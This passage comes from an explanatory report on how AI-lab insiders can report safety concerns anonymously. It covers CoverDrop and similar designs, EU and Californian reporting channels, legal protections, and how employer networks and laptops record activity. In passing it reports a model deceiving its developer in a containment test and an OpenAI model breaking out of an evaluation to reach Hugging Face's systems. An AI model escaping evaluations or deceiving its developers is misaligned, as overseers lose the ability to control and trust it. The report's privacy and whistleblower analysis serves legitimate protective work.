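Where those users live matters too. The Guardian's app is most popular in Britain and Europe, but many of its tips come from the United States and Australia. Luke Hoyland, who leads the newspaper's investigations developers, told Tobitt that quite a lot of people there were probably downloading the app to make contact. They are easier to pick out than regular readers. If Dana works in San Francisco and installs the app the evening after the failed containment test, the app store records the date, and the carrier can record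 the phone's first connection to the Guardian. These records would give an investigator a weak lead, as a newly opened Signal account would.

### What CoverDrop does not protect

Secure Messaging is for making contact and carries only short texts. If Dana sent a 5-megabyte test report through it in 512-byte pieces, at four messages a day, the transfer would take more than six years. For daily cover traffic to hide a file that size, each of a million phones would have to send 5 megabytes of dummy messages a day. Sources with documents can use the post or SecureDrop instead, though each leaves its own traces.

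Conversations also usually move to another channel after a few messages, often because the journalist finds the delays tiresome and suggests Signal or a phone call. Dana then has only the protection of the new channel. If that is Signal, anyone with a delivery log could begin a statistical disclosure attack. By then the journalist can at least advise Dana on the choice of channel, which is much of what the workshop participants wanted from a first contact.

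Spyware that records the screen defeats the system completely, since Dana has to read and type the message somewhere.

Dana must also trust the Guardian. The CoverNode can tell real messages from dummies, and the newspaper's cloud services handle the network address of every phone that sends either. Someone who obtained the CoverNode's keys and a record of the incoming traffic could find the addresses that sent real messages, though the inner encryption would still protect the text. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues proposed passing messages through mixes at several news organisations, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them, but the deployed version uses only the Guardian's. Dana probably can't use Tor as well, because the designers recommend blocking Tor connections to limit abuse.

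7ASecurity's auditors tested an earlier version for 44 working days in January and February 2024. Their *Pentest Report* lists seven vulnerabilities, none rated high or critical. One let a person holding an unlocked Android phone read messages without the passphrase if the owner had left the message screen open in the background. The developers fixed it during the test. The auditors examined sample apps instead of the Guardian's own app, and the journalists' software was not ready, so the findings do not cover everything readers now use.

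7ASecurity also warned of an "n−1" attack in unusual conditions, in which an attacker fills all but one place in a batch with known messages and then watches where the remaining message goes. The fresh encryption at the CoverNode makes this harder, but the auditors also suggested varying the batch size and always including some dummies, even when real messages could fill the batch.

Hoyland said the tips The Guardian received through the app were far better than those from any other channel and had led to front-page stories. The newspaper gave no examples because they might help identify sources, so outsiders cannot check this. The claim is still plausible because the app guides people to include names, dates and evidence in their first message.

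### Three other designs

AdLeaks, the 2013 design that aims to conceal that a whistleblower exists, uses online advertisements as cover. An ad on an ordinary web page contains a small program that encrypts a zero and sends it to AdLeaks. An insider's modified browser sends an encrypted piece of a report instead. The encryption lets servers add messages together without decrypting them. Adding a thousand zeros to a piece of a report leaves it unchanged, so the recipient has to decrypt only the total. If two real pieces fall into the same total, they garble each other, so the sender needs to send spare copies in advance.

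Advertising could hide insiders among many more people than a newspaper's app could. But insiders would need special software, which could incriminate them if anyone found it, and many people block ads. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues also object that a platform built on ad networks cannot guarantee delivery.

Express, which Eskandarian and colleagues published in 2021, hides which mailbox a message is for. It uses two servers that hold matching sets of mailboxes. In a toy version with four mailboxes and a one-bit message, Dana might send 1, 0, 1, 1 to the first server and 1, 0, 0, 1 to the second. Each server combines its four bits with the contents of its four mailboxes. The two lists differ only in the third position, so when the owner of the third mailbox combines the contents from both servers, Dana's bit appears there. The combined contents of the other mailboxes don't change. Each list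 looks random by itself, and Express compresses the lists so Dana doesn't have to send an entry for every mailbox.

If the two servers compare their lists, they can find the mailbox. Express therefore hides the mailbox only if the operators don't collude and nobody can compel both. A regulator and a newspaper in different countries might be a suitable pair. Express doesn't need to hold messages for an hour while a batch fills, but both servers have to update every mailbox for every message. It also doesn't hide that Dana contacted the service, so an insider would still need other people to send dummy messages.

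Deniable messaging hides private messages inside ordinary ones. In DenIM, a research system built on Signal's protocol, each message includes padding equal to a fixed fraction *q* of the visible text. If *q* is 0.5, a 200-byte message carries 100 bytes of padding. Dana could chat with a friend while the padding carried part of a report to an official. The server removes the hidden part and holds it until someone sends the official an ordinary message, then puts it into that message's padding. Network observers see only the ordinary chats, but whoever runs the server can see who is writing to whom.

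DenIM's privacy depends on the assumption that having something hidden to send doesn't change how people chat. Someone in a hurry might send the friend ten quick messages to push the report through. An attacker can look for such bursts, then for another user who receives enough messages to have collected the hidden text and soon answers with a burst of their own.

In 2025 simulations with ten users, an ordinary statistical disclosure attack failed against DenIM, but a search for matching bursts often worked. When only the two people in the hidden conversation hurried, the search found them in all three runs at every setting of *q* from 0.12 to 0.84. It failed in all three at 1.08, where the padding is larger than the message. When all ten users hurried, the search was reliable only between 0.24 and 0.48. The exact settings mean little because ten users is a very small group and a real service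 would have far more accidental matches. But an insider who has just seen a failed safety test is likely to be in a hurry. Hurrying is less risky with CoverDrop because the app sends two messages after each use, however many are waiting, though Dana could still stand out by opening it twenty times in an evening.

### What a regulator or safety group would need

The Guardian has published CoverDrop's code under a licence that lets anyone use it. As of March 2026, no other newsroom was thought to have adopted it, though several had copied the code and some were in talks with the Guardian. An adopter would need a secure room for the mix and a spare, an offline master key that staff replace every year, and people to answer the messages. A national regulator could manage all of that, but it would find it harder to attract enough users for their cover traffic to hide a real message.

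If an AI safety group released its own app and attracted 2,000 daily users, those users would send about 8,000 messages a day. Under the example settings, the mix would need twelve and a half days to collect its minimum of 100,000 messages. If the group lowered the minimum to about 330, the mix could publish every hour, but each batch would come from only about 170 phones. Having the app would also suggest an interest in reporting AI risks, much as using Tor suggests an interest in hiding.

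People need to install the app for some unrelated reason and open it often. A tax authority's app may have millions of users, but most open it only a few times a year and would send almost no dummy messages under the deployed schedule. A public weather app would be much better. The government would have to tell users that their phones were providing cover for whistleblowers, and insiders would have to trust whoever ran the mix, especially if their report criticised a government project.

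It may be more realistic for safety groups to use the cover traffic of an existing news app. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues suggest that small news organisations could benefit from the traffic of larger ones, and that readers of one newspaper's app might eventually be able to write to journalists at another. In the Guardian's app, a recipient is essentially a name and a public key, and several staff can already share one address as a "desk". A newspaper could add a desk for a group of safety organisations, and only those organisations would be able to decrypt its messages. The newspaper's mix could still count the messages the desk received. Editors might also be reluctant to carry messages for a regulator, since they usually want to stay independent of the state.

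An internal hotline could give a reporter an unusually good crowd to hide in. If a developer installed the software on all 2,000 employees' laptops and each laptop sent one 800-byte message an hour, the total would be about 38 megabytes a day. All thirty people who had opened the test report would be sending dummy messages, whatever newspapers they read. An outside company would have to run the mix, because otherwise the developer could separate the real messages from the dummies. Even then, Dana would be writing the report on a laptop that the developer controls.

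## What regulators, hotlines and intermediaries record about a report

Most places that accept reports from AI insiders use something simpler than CoverDrop, such as a web form, a hotline or a lawyer. The software each one uses partly determines what it records. The law determines who may see those records and what an employer may do if it works out who made the report.

### The EU AI Office's tool

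The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an online whistleblower tool. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), this was the first channel a regulator had offered specifically for AI. AIWI had advised the Office on its policies, so it is not a neutral source. It also acknowledged that it could not verify the promised protections in practice.

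The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models or of certain other AI systems. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) includes employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management in this group. Users don't have to work in the EU, so Dana could use the tool from California.

Dana would fill in a form in any official EU language and attach documents, without giving a name. The European Commission describes a secure inbox where the AI Office posts updates and questions and the insider can reply anonymously. Three staff members receive all the reports, and they need the insider's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Dana has to return to the inbox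 to read these messages. Checking weekly for six months would mean 26 visits, each of which could leave a record on the network Dana used.

A second European Commission portal, for complaints about AI systems, looks similar but requires people to give their identity and contact details, according to the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. On its page *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, links to both portals, whose addresses differ by a single word.

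The links also show that both portals are on the domain of Integrity Line, hotline software sold by the German company EQS Group, so the Commission does not host the tool itself. The whistleblower portal's address contains the words "ai-act-whistleblower". The operator of a local network can usually identify the site, so an office Wi-Fi log could show that phrase next to the name of Dana's laptop, which would reveal much more than an entry for Signal.

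### What the outside host keeps

According to EQS, its servers store no network addresses, location data or device specifications. Its clients' privacy notices support this. NADA Germany, the national anti-doping agency, tells users of its Integrity Line portal that the system doesn't store their network address and that EQS cannot read the reports. The portal does put a cookie on the visitor's device to maintain the session, but the cookie stops working when the visitor closes the browser. The AI Office's portal probably works in a similar way, but each client sets its own terms, so these notices don't bind the AI Office.

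As with Signal, someone who hacked the host, or obtained an order against it, could start recording the network addresses that its servers receive but do not store. Tor Browser would hide Dana's address from the host, provided the portal accepts connections from Tor. The Commission's description of the tool mentions neither Tor nor an onion address, so Dana would have to test this from a safe network. SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks can both run as onion services, which are designed to be reached through Tor.

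The Commission has used outside hosts for this purpose since 2017, when it opened an anonymous tool for reporting cartels. Jones Day's *European Commission Launches Competition Law Anonymous Whistleblower Tool* (2017) explains that the provider passes on the text of each message without data such as the sender's network address. The Commission then has no address to lose or hand over, but Dana has to trust the provider instead. The cartel tool has received about 100 reports a year, according to *Closing information gaps in DMA enforcement* (Hinck and van den Boom, 2025), a study of a similar tool for complaints about large digital platforms. With so few reports, someone who could see connections to the host would have few to sort through.

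### What "certified encryption" covers

The Commission also promises "certified encryption mechanisms", a phrase that Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* and other announcements repeated. EQS says it encrypts the content of reports with PGP, an established public-key system, and protects connections with HTTPS. It is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, which means an auditor has checked that it assesses its security risks and follows its own controls. The certificate is a good sign, but it does not prove that the software has no flaws or that nobody keeps a log.

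Encryption protects the report on its way to the recipient and while it sits on the host's servers. It does not hide Dana's visit to the portal, remove identifying details from an attached file, or control what the recipient does after decrypting the report.

That last stage can be long at the European Central Bank (ECB), which takes reports about banks through a platform run by EQS (ECB, 2020). According to its privacy statement, ECB staff copy each report into the ECB's own case system and then delete the personal data from the platform. If the report is relevant to banking supervision, the ECB keeps those data for 15 years after closing the case, so an insider who considered only the platform would overlook the copy that lasts longest. The ECB may use AI tools to summarise or translate what it receives. It will not reveal an informant's identity without consent unless a court orders it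 to.

Hinck and van den Boom distinguish full anonymity, in which nobody knows who the informant is, from partial anonymity, in which the authority knows but keeps it confidential. The Commission's tools allow both. A fully anonymous report is harder to check, so the authority may never open a case unless the informant adds details, and those details might identify the informant.

When it follows up, the AI Office can reduce this risk by asking the developer for every containment test in the past year. If it asks about only one test on one date, the developer can list the thirty people who opened that test's report.

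### The internal channel that SB 53 requires

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers in California to give some employees an anonymous way to tell the company about dangers. A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found in January that OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests. Other companies very probably meet them now.

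The channel is for "covered employees", defined by law as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That might mean a small safety team, or it might include everyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can count as such an incident. The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts may have to decide. It also argues that California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of law through the channel, if the company lets them use it.

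Restricting access to the form makes anonymous reports easier to trace. Suppose thirty people opened the test report, but only ten of them are among the 300 covered employees whom the developer allows to use the form. A report submitted through the form then narrows the possible reporters from thirty to ten. If the form requires the normal company login, the login identifies the reporter.

The law also requires the developer to send monthly updates to the person who reported. To do that for someone whose name it doesn't know, it needs an inbox or a case number, and Dana has to keep checking for updates. Every quarter, the company must tell its officers and directors about the reports and its responses, leaving out any who are accused in the report. This makes it harder for managers to suppress a warning, but more people read the details.

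SB 53 does not specify who should run the reporting channel. The Institute for Law & AI warns that employees may avoid a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report. The law sets no confidentiality procedure and does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify the person who reported. The institute thinks companies will often be able to identify people who use the channel.

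### What the companies have published

The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' policies in late 2025, before SB 53 took effect:

| Developer | Public whistleblowing policy | What else was public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | A hotline on Integrity Line |
| Anthropic | No, but it planned to share more | Three internal channels for safety concerns |
| Google DeepMind | No | Google's code of conduct, which also covers its extended workforce |
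| Meta | No | A hotline on Integrity Line and a code that refers to an unpublished policy |
| xAI | No | A statement that staff can tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | A code of ethics that directs reports to a compliance officer |
| DeepSeek | No | Nothing found |
| Z.ai | No | Nothing found |

A developer that meets SB 53's thresholds must now have an anonymous channel whether or not it publishes a policy. Anthropic and OpenAI also described technical protections for confidentiality in their answers to the institute's survey. Even if a developer promises not to retaliate, an insider would need to know before using its hotline whether it requires a login, what it logs, who can read the logs, and whether the security team can ask for them.

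EQS's software carries reports for OpenAI's hotline, Meta's hotline and the AI Office. This overlap is less worrying if EQS cannot read the reports, as its clients' notices state. But visitors to a company's hotline and visitors to its regulator's portal still connect to the same vendor, so a serious break-in at EQS could expose both groups.

### Reports to California authorities

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of law. They can report it to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. SB 53 adds protection for covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", even if nobody has broken a law. The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50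 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

For an employee such as Dana, the two laws work out roughly as follows:

| Dana tells | Information about a breach of law | Information about a danger that breaks no law |
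|---|---|---|
| The state attorney general or a federal authority | Protected | Protected if Dana is a covered employee and the danger meets the catastrophic-risk test |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Protected | Not protected |
| A manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Protected | Same conditions as for the attorney general |
| The EU AI Office | Uncertain, since section 1102.5 concerns state, federal and local law | No clear protection |
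| A safety group, intermediary or journalist | Generally not protected | Generally not protected |

Dana's failed containment test may not fit neatly in either column. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer in a test designed to provoke deception does not count either. But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If the company promised in its framework to pause deployment after such a failure and did not, Dana could report a breach of law without estimating how many people might die. The same applies if the company made a materially misleading public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

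Neither law protects contractors, although developers often use them to test models. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors from SB 53's protections among the changes made before the bill passed. Some long-term contractors might persuade a court that they are really employees.

The Institute for Law & AI found nothing in SB 53 that requires the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services to keep an insider's identity confidential. The state's older hotline law requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review of the call, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. Neither provision guarantees secrecy once an investigation is under way. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert. That could help officials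 ask about a problem without repeating an insider's wording.

### How metadata affects a retaliation claim

If the company dismisses Dana, Dana first has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, to a high standard, that it would have dismissed Dana anyway. Anonymity makes the first step harder, because the company can say it did not know who made the report.

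The company's own records may be the best evidence against that answer. If its security team searched Dana's file history the day after a regulator called, and Dana lost the job a week later, a court could infer that the company believed Dana had made the report. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation against someone the employer believes has reported or may report, so the employer need not know who reported. An employer would also break the law if it mistook a security researcher for the source because of Tor use and punished that person for reporting.

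Dana may also have to prove having made the report. The login details for a portal's inbox could serve as proof, but the company would treat them as evidence against Dana if it found them on a work laptop. Leaving them with a lawyer preserves the proof and keeps it off the laptop.

California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower provisions, which is a modest penalty for companies of this size. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, because a court can award damages and order the company to stop retaliating.

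### Anonymous tips to the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates what companies tell investors. A safety concern belongs there only if it also suggests a breach of securities law, such as a developer telling investors that a model had passed a test it had failed.

Anyone can send the SEC an anonymous tip. Successful tips can earn 10 to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million, but an anonymous insider who wants to remain eligible must use a lawyer. The SEC's rules set out how this works:

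1. Dana completes and signs the tip form and gives it to the lawyer.
2. The lawyer verifies Dana's identity, checks the form and keeps the signed original.
3. The lawyer submits the tip to the SEC without Dana's name.
4. If the SEC suspects deliberate falsehoods, it can demand the signed form, and Dana must agree to this in advance.
5. Dana must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays an award.

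Dana would not be fully anonymous in Hinck and van den Boom's sense, because the lawyer knows who Dana is. But the SEC's server receives the law firm's network address instead of Dana's, and the lawyer can answer technical questions without Dana having to log in anywhere. The remaining risk is Dana's contact with the lawyer. In American law, professional privilege generally protects the advice a client seeks but not the fact that the client consulted a lawyer, so a call from Dana's phone to a firm known for whistleblower cases could be nearly as revealing as a call to the SEC.

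Federal law forbids the SEC from disclosing information that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity. The main exceptions are evidence it must give a defendant in a public proceeding and information it shares with certain other authorities. The SEC's rules also forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency. According to LawAI, lawyers for current and former OpenAI employees complained to the SEC in 2024 that the company's agreements broke those rules.

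An insider can report to both the SEC and the EU AI Office. AIWI notes that an insider who reports to the AI Office does not automatically lose US protection, but has to follow the SEC's procedure separately and should see a lawyer first.

### Psst and the AI Whistleblower Initiative

Intermediaries can help an insider decide which of these routes fits. AIWI connects insiders, including those who want to remain anonymous, with pro bono lawyers and provides the lawyers with technical expertise. Psst accepts encrypted reports from any country and, according to Developments Today's *Whistleblowing Goes Global*, can pass them to regulators, academic researchers or public interest organisations, depending on the concern.

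Each time an intermediary passes on a report, another organisation opens a file on it, and that organisation has its own email system, staff and rules for deleting records. An insider can limit this by agreeing beforehand who may receive the report and in what form. Psst encourages people to submit internal emails, test results and meeting notes because, without them, an anonymous account is easy to dismiss.

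Submitting documents carries a legal risk. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. Dana could show the test report to a lawyer for that purpose, but sending the same file to a safety group could lead to a lawsuit or even prosecution. LawAI gives good reasons for not protecting every disclosure. If the law did so, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and a public description of a dangerous capability could help someone reproduce it.

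The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were accused of disclosing information to this kind of outside group. An intermediary's lawyer may be able to take Dana on as a client, in which case both privilege and the trade-secret immunity could apply. Dana should settle that before sending any documents, because neither applies to a nonprofit's ordinary inbox.

SecureDrop and CoverDrop hide contact better than a typical government form, but they usually connect insiders with journalists, and California's whistleblower laws generally do not protect someone who goes to the press. The state's constitution prevents courts from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to name a source, though federal courts offer less certain protection. Neither protection stops an employer from searching its own records.

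### Protection in Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive broadly forbids retaliation. Once insiders show that they made a report within its scope and then suffered harm, the employer has to justify what it did. People who reported anonymously keep this protection if someone identifies them later.

The Directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. Until then, the Commission warned, the law did not protect insiders whose employers punished them for breaking a confidentiality agreement to report such a breach. Some reports already qualified under other EU laws, such as those on product safety or privacy.

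Protection also depends on national law, because each member state implements a directive through its own legislation. By July 2024 the Commission had opened proceedings against 24 states for failing to put the Whistleblower Directive fully into law. An insider in Dublin or Paris should therefore check the national rules as well as the date. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it is also uncertain whether the protection covers risks from a model that a company uses only internally. Some of the most serious safety reports could be about such models.

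None of this would protect Dana, whose contract is under California law. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* points out that American workers can use the AI Office's channel but that the Office cannot protect them from retaliation. Their main safeguard is the Office's promise of confidentiality.

### The federal bill

Congress has been considering a national rule. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover warnings about any "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

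All three were still proposals on 20 August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, urged Congress to strengthen them. They thought the defence bill offered the best chance of a vote. Their example of the gap in current law was the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether any existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

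The bill would help Dana more after identification than before it, because a ban on retaliation gives an employer a reason not to act on what it learns from its logs but does not remove the logs.

### Who may reveal or look for an insider

The Whistleblower Directive has the strictest of these rules for recipients. Without the insider's explicit consent, people who handle a report may not disclose the insider's identity, or any information from which someone could deduce it, beyond authorised staff. That wording is broad enough to cover a login time or a job title. Courts and investigators can still obtain the identity where the law makes this necessary and proportionate. The AI Office, an EU rather than a national body, has voluntarily committed to the same standard of confidentiality.

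The Directive also applies this duty to companies' internal hotlines, so hotline staff at a European developer may not pass an insider's details to the security team. It contains no equally explicit ban on the security team searching other logs for the same person. SB 53 neither imposes this duty on internal hotlines nor bans such searches.

A British banking case shows that a regulator can punish an attempt to identify an anonymous reporter. In June 2016 Barclays received an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a senior recruit and about the role of its chief executive, Jes Staley, in dealing with those concerns at a previous employer. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written it. Colleagues told him that this was inappropriate, but he asked again the following month, apparently because he mistakenly believed the bank had cleared the matter. The security team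 got help from a US law enforcement agency but did not identify the author.

In May 2018 Britain's two main financial regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430 after finding that he had a conflict of interest and should have kept away from the investigation. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, and in December New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million. The whistleblower stayed anonymous throughout, so nobody had to prove retaliation.

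The British regulators could do this because senior bankers are personally subject to conduct rules, including a duty to act with due skill, care and diligence. California has no comparable rules for executives of AI developers. If an executive there ordered the same search, an insider would probably have to wait for a demotion or dismissal before bringing a claim. The executive could also call the search a leak investigation, sometimes truthfully, since a developer has to be able to find out who took its model weights.

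A developer could make this distinction in its own hotline policy. Its security team could still search logs for signs of theft, but would need an outside lawyer's approval before comparing those logs with an anonymous safety report. The hotline's host could also withhold the exact time of each report, which would make the comparison harder to do in secret.

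## Office networks, work laptops and personal phones

An AI developer's office network and laptops log what employees do all day, whether or not anyone has made a report. The company can record a message before the laptop encrypts it, read one after a phone decrypts it, or log the connection that carried it, all without breaking encryption.

### What the office network records

Suppose Dana stays at the office and opens a regulator's report form on a personal phone, using the company Wi-Fi. Several things happen that the network can log:

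1. The phone joins the Wi-Fi. Modern phones give each network a made-up hardware address, which makes them harder to recognise. If employees log in with their company username, though, the log links the phone to Dana anyway.
2. The phone asks a name server for the numerical address of `report.regulator.example`. By default it asks the server that the office network provides, usually without encryption.
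3. The phone connects to that address.
4. The browser sends the first message of the TLS connection, called the Client Hello. It includes the site's name in readable form, because one server may host thousands of sites and has to know which certificate to present.
5. Dana fills in the form and attaches the test report. The network equipment counts the data going each way until the connection closes.

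Many companies keep a one-line summary of each connection, called a flow record. They often keep these records for months, since they may discover a break-in long after it happened. Dana's record might list the phone, the regulator's server, a start at 14:10 and an end at 14:16, with 5.3 megabytes sent and 0.4 received. It wouldn't include the text of the form, but the company knows that its test report is a 5.2-megabyte file, so it could suspect that Dana sent the report to the regulator.

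A match on size alone is weak evidence. Suppose the thirty people who opened the report made 3,000 uploads that week, and one upload in 200 happens to be within 2% of the report's size. About 15 uploads would then match by chance. If only ten of the 3,000 went to a regulator, a newspaper or a messaging service, the expected number of chance matches among those ten is 0.05. So the destination matters much more than the size. Signal rounds attachments up to the next in a series of sizes about 5% apart, which makes matching slightly less precise but still reveals a file's approximate size.

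### What Encrypted Client Hello removes

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) is an extension to TLS that hides the site's name in step 4. The website's operator or hosting company publishes an encryption key alongside the site's address. Dana's browser fetches the key during the name lookup, then writes two versions of the Client Hello. The outer version is readable and contains a general name belonging to the hosting company. The browser uses the published key to encrypt the inner version, which contains the regulator's name. The hosting company decrypts the inner version and continues the connection with the right site.

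Chrome and Firefox turned on ECH for most users in 2023. When a site does not support ECH, these browsers can send a dummy field that looks like the real one, so an observer learns little from seeing it.

ECH does not encrypt the name lookup in step 2. If Dana's phone sends that lookup unencrypted, the office network can read the regulator's name before the browser hides it. The phone would also need encrypted lookups, which go to an outside name server over a protected connection. A company can block the best-known of these servers on its own network.

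ECH also does not hide the address in step 3, so how much it helps depends on where the site is hosted. If the regulator's form shares an address with 100,000 other sites at a large hosting company, someone monitoring the office network can tell only that Dana visited one of them. If the regulator runs its own server at its own address, the address alone identifies the regulator. Dana cannot change this, because the site's operator decides where to host it and whether to support ECH. Times and sizes also stay visible, so the flow record still shows a 5.3-megabyte upload at 14:10.

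### What a company certificate restores

On a work laptop, the employer can undo all of these protections. A browser trusts a website if an organisation on the laptop's list of certificate authorities has vouched for it, and the employer can add itself to that list.

When Dana opens the regulator's form on such a laptop, a company server called an inspection proxy intercepts the connection. The proxy makes its own encrypted connection to the regulator. It also creates a certificate in the regulator's name, signs it with the company's key and presents it to the laptop. The browser accepts this certificate and shows no warning. The laptop's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which can read everything Dana and the regulator's site send each other. The employer can also turn off ECH in the browser's settings.

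| Can the office network read it? | Ordinary encrypted site | ECH with encrypted lookups | Work laptop with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the site | Yes | Only if the address gives it away | Yes |
| Address of the server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text typed into a form | No | No | Yes |
| Attached files | No | No | Yes |
| Time and amount of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Companies inspect network traffic to catch malware and stolen files, and many exempt traffic to banks and health services to protect employees' privacy. Traffic to a regulator's reporting portal should be exempt too, but an insider can't assume that it is.

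Inspection works less well on Signal, because its apps accept only certificates from Signal's own authority and won't connect through an inspection proxy. The company must either block the connection or let it through unread. Even if a proxy could open the outer connection, only the recipient's device could decrypt the messages inside. A personal phone without the company's certificate is also safe from inspection, because its browser would show a warning if the company tried to inspect its traffic.

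### Work laptops

Security software on a work laptop doesn't need the network at all. Most large companies install several kinds, and they record different things:

| Software | What it typically records |
|---|---|
| Device management | Installed apps, system version, whether the disk is encrypted |
| Threat detection | Every program that starts, the files it creates, the addresses it contacts, USB devices |
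| Data loss prevention | Files and text that someone uploads, prints, pastes or copies to a USB stick |
| Activity monitoring | Screenshots, keystrokes, titles of open windows |

ECH doesn't help against threat detection software, which can log that Signal's desktop app or Tor Browser started at 14:09 and contacted an outside server at 14:10. Data loss prevention software can recognise the test report by its contents, even if Dana has renamed the file. Activity monitoring is the most intrusive, since it can capture a message as Dana types it. Fewer companies use it, and some turn it on only for employees already under investigation.

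Dana's own accounts can bring private activity onto the laptop. Suppose Dana installed Signal's desktop app on the work laptop a year ago and linked it to the phone. Signal syncs messages between linked devices, so a message that Dana writes at home on the phone also appears, decrypted, on the laptop. A personal browser profile can also copy Dana's home search history to the laptop. In 2024 the security company Sevco found that Apple's iPhone Mirroring feature, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac, could add the apps on an employee's personal iPhone to the employer's list of software on a work Mac.

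Taking the laptop home or to a café changes very little, because its software keeps recording and many companies route its traffic through their own servers wherever it is.

### Management profiles on personal phones

Many employees read work email on their own phones, and the employer may ask them to install a management profile first. The type of profile determines how much the employer can see, which people tend to overestimate for some types and underestimate for others.

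Apple's User Enrollment is designed for phones that employees own. It stores work data separately and lets the employer control only the apps and accounts the employer has added. The employer can't list Dana's personal apps, so it would not learn that Signal was on the phone. Android's work profile has a similar boundary. Apple's older Device Enrollment gives the employer more control and a list of every app on the phone, and some companies still use it on phones they don't own.

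| Phone | Apps the employer can list | Traffic the employer can route through its own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, no profile | None | None |
| Personal iPhone, User Enrollment | Those it installed | From work apps and accounts |
| Personal Android, work profile | Those in the work profile | From the work profile |
| iPhone, Device Enrollment | All | Potentially all |
| Company-owned, fully managed | All | All |

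Apple's management system has no command for reading a person's messages, photos, call records or browsing history under any of these types. Android is similar for personal phones. On fully managed phones, however, a feature Google added in 2025 lets employers archive ordinary text messages after the phone has decrypted them. The feature works with Google's own messaging app, not Signal.

A management profile is therefore a poor way for an employer to find out whom Dana has been messaging on Signal. Asking Dana to unlock the phone is much easier.

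### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI reportedly did this in September 2026 to Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Most public information about the phones comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, which broke the news of the dismissals and later published a fuller account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | *The Information* publishes an article on a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model |
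| September | OpenAI's security team meets the three and asks them to unlock their personal phones |
| 1 October | OpenAI dismisses them, and the *Journal* reports it the same day |
| 8 October | The three publish a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies |
| 9 October | OpenAI defends the dismissals in a public statement |
| 29 October | Twenty House Democrats write to OpenAI |

The article on Astra described a design that reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to follow. Safety researchers care about this because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to catch it planning something harmful. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells the *Journal*'s account, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak of internal design details and tried to trace its source.

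How the company arrived at these three is not public. Korbak would have been an obvious person to question, whoever the source was. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Korbak had worked on why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Balesni had also worked on monitoring models' reasoning. People with that expertise know the facts in such an article and are also the most likely to object to the design, so an investigator would have two reasons to suspect them even if they had told nobody.

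The security team asked the three to unlock their phones and then show their Signal chats. It suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher then at Redwood Research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that the company found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Greenblatt. The Free Press Journal attributes the chats to only "some of" the three.

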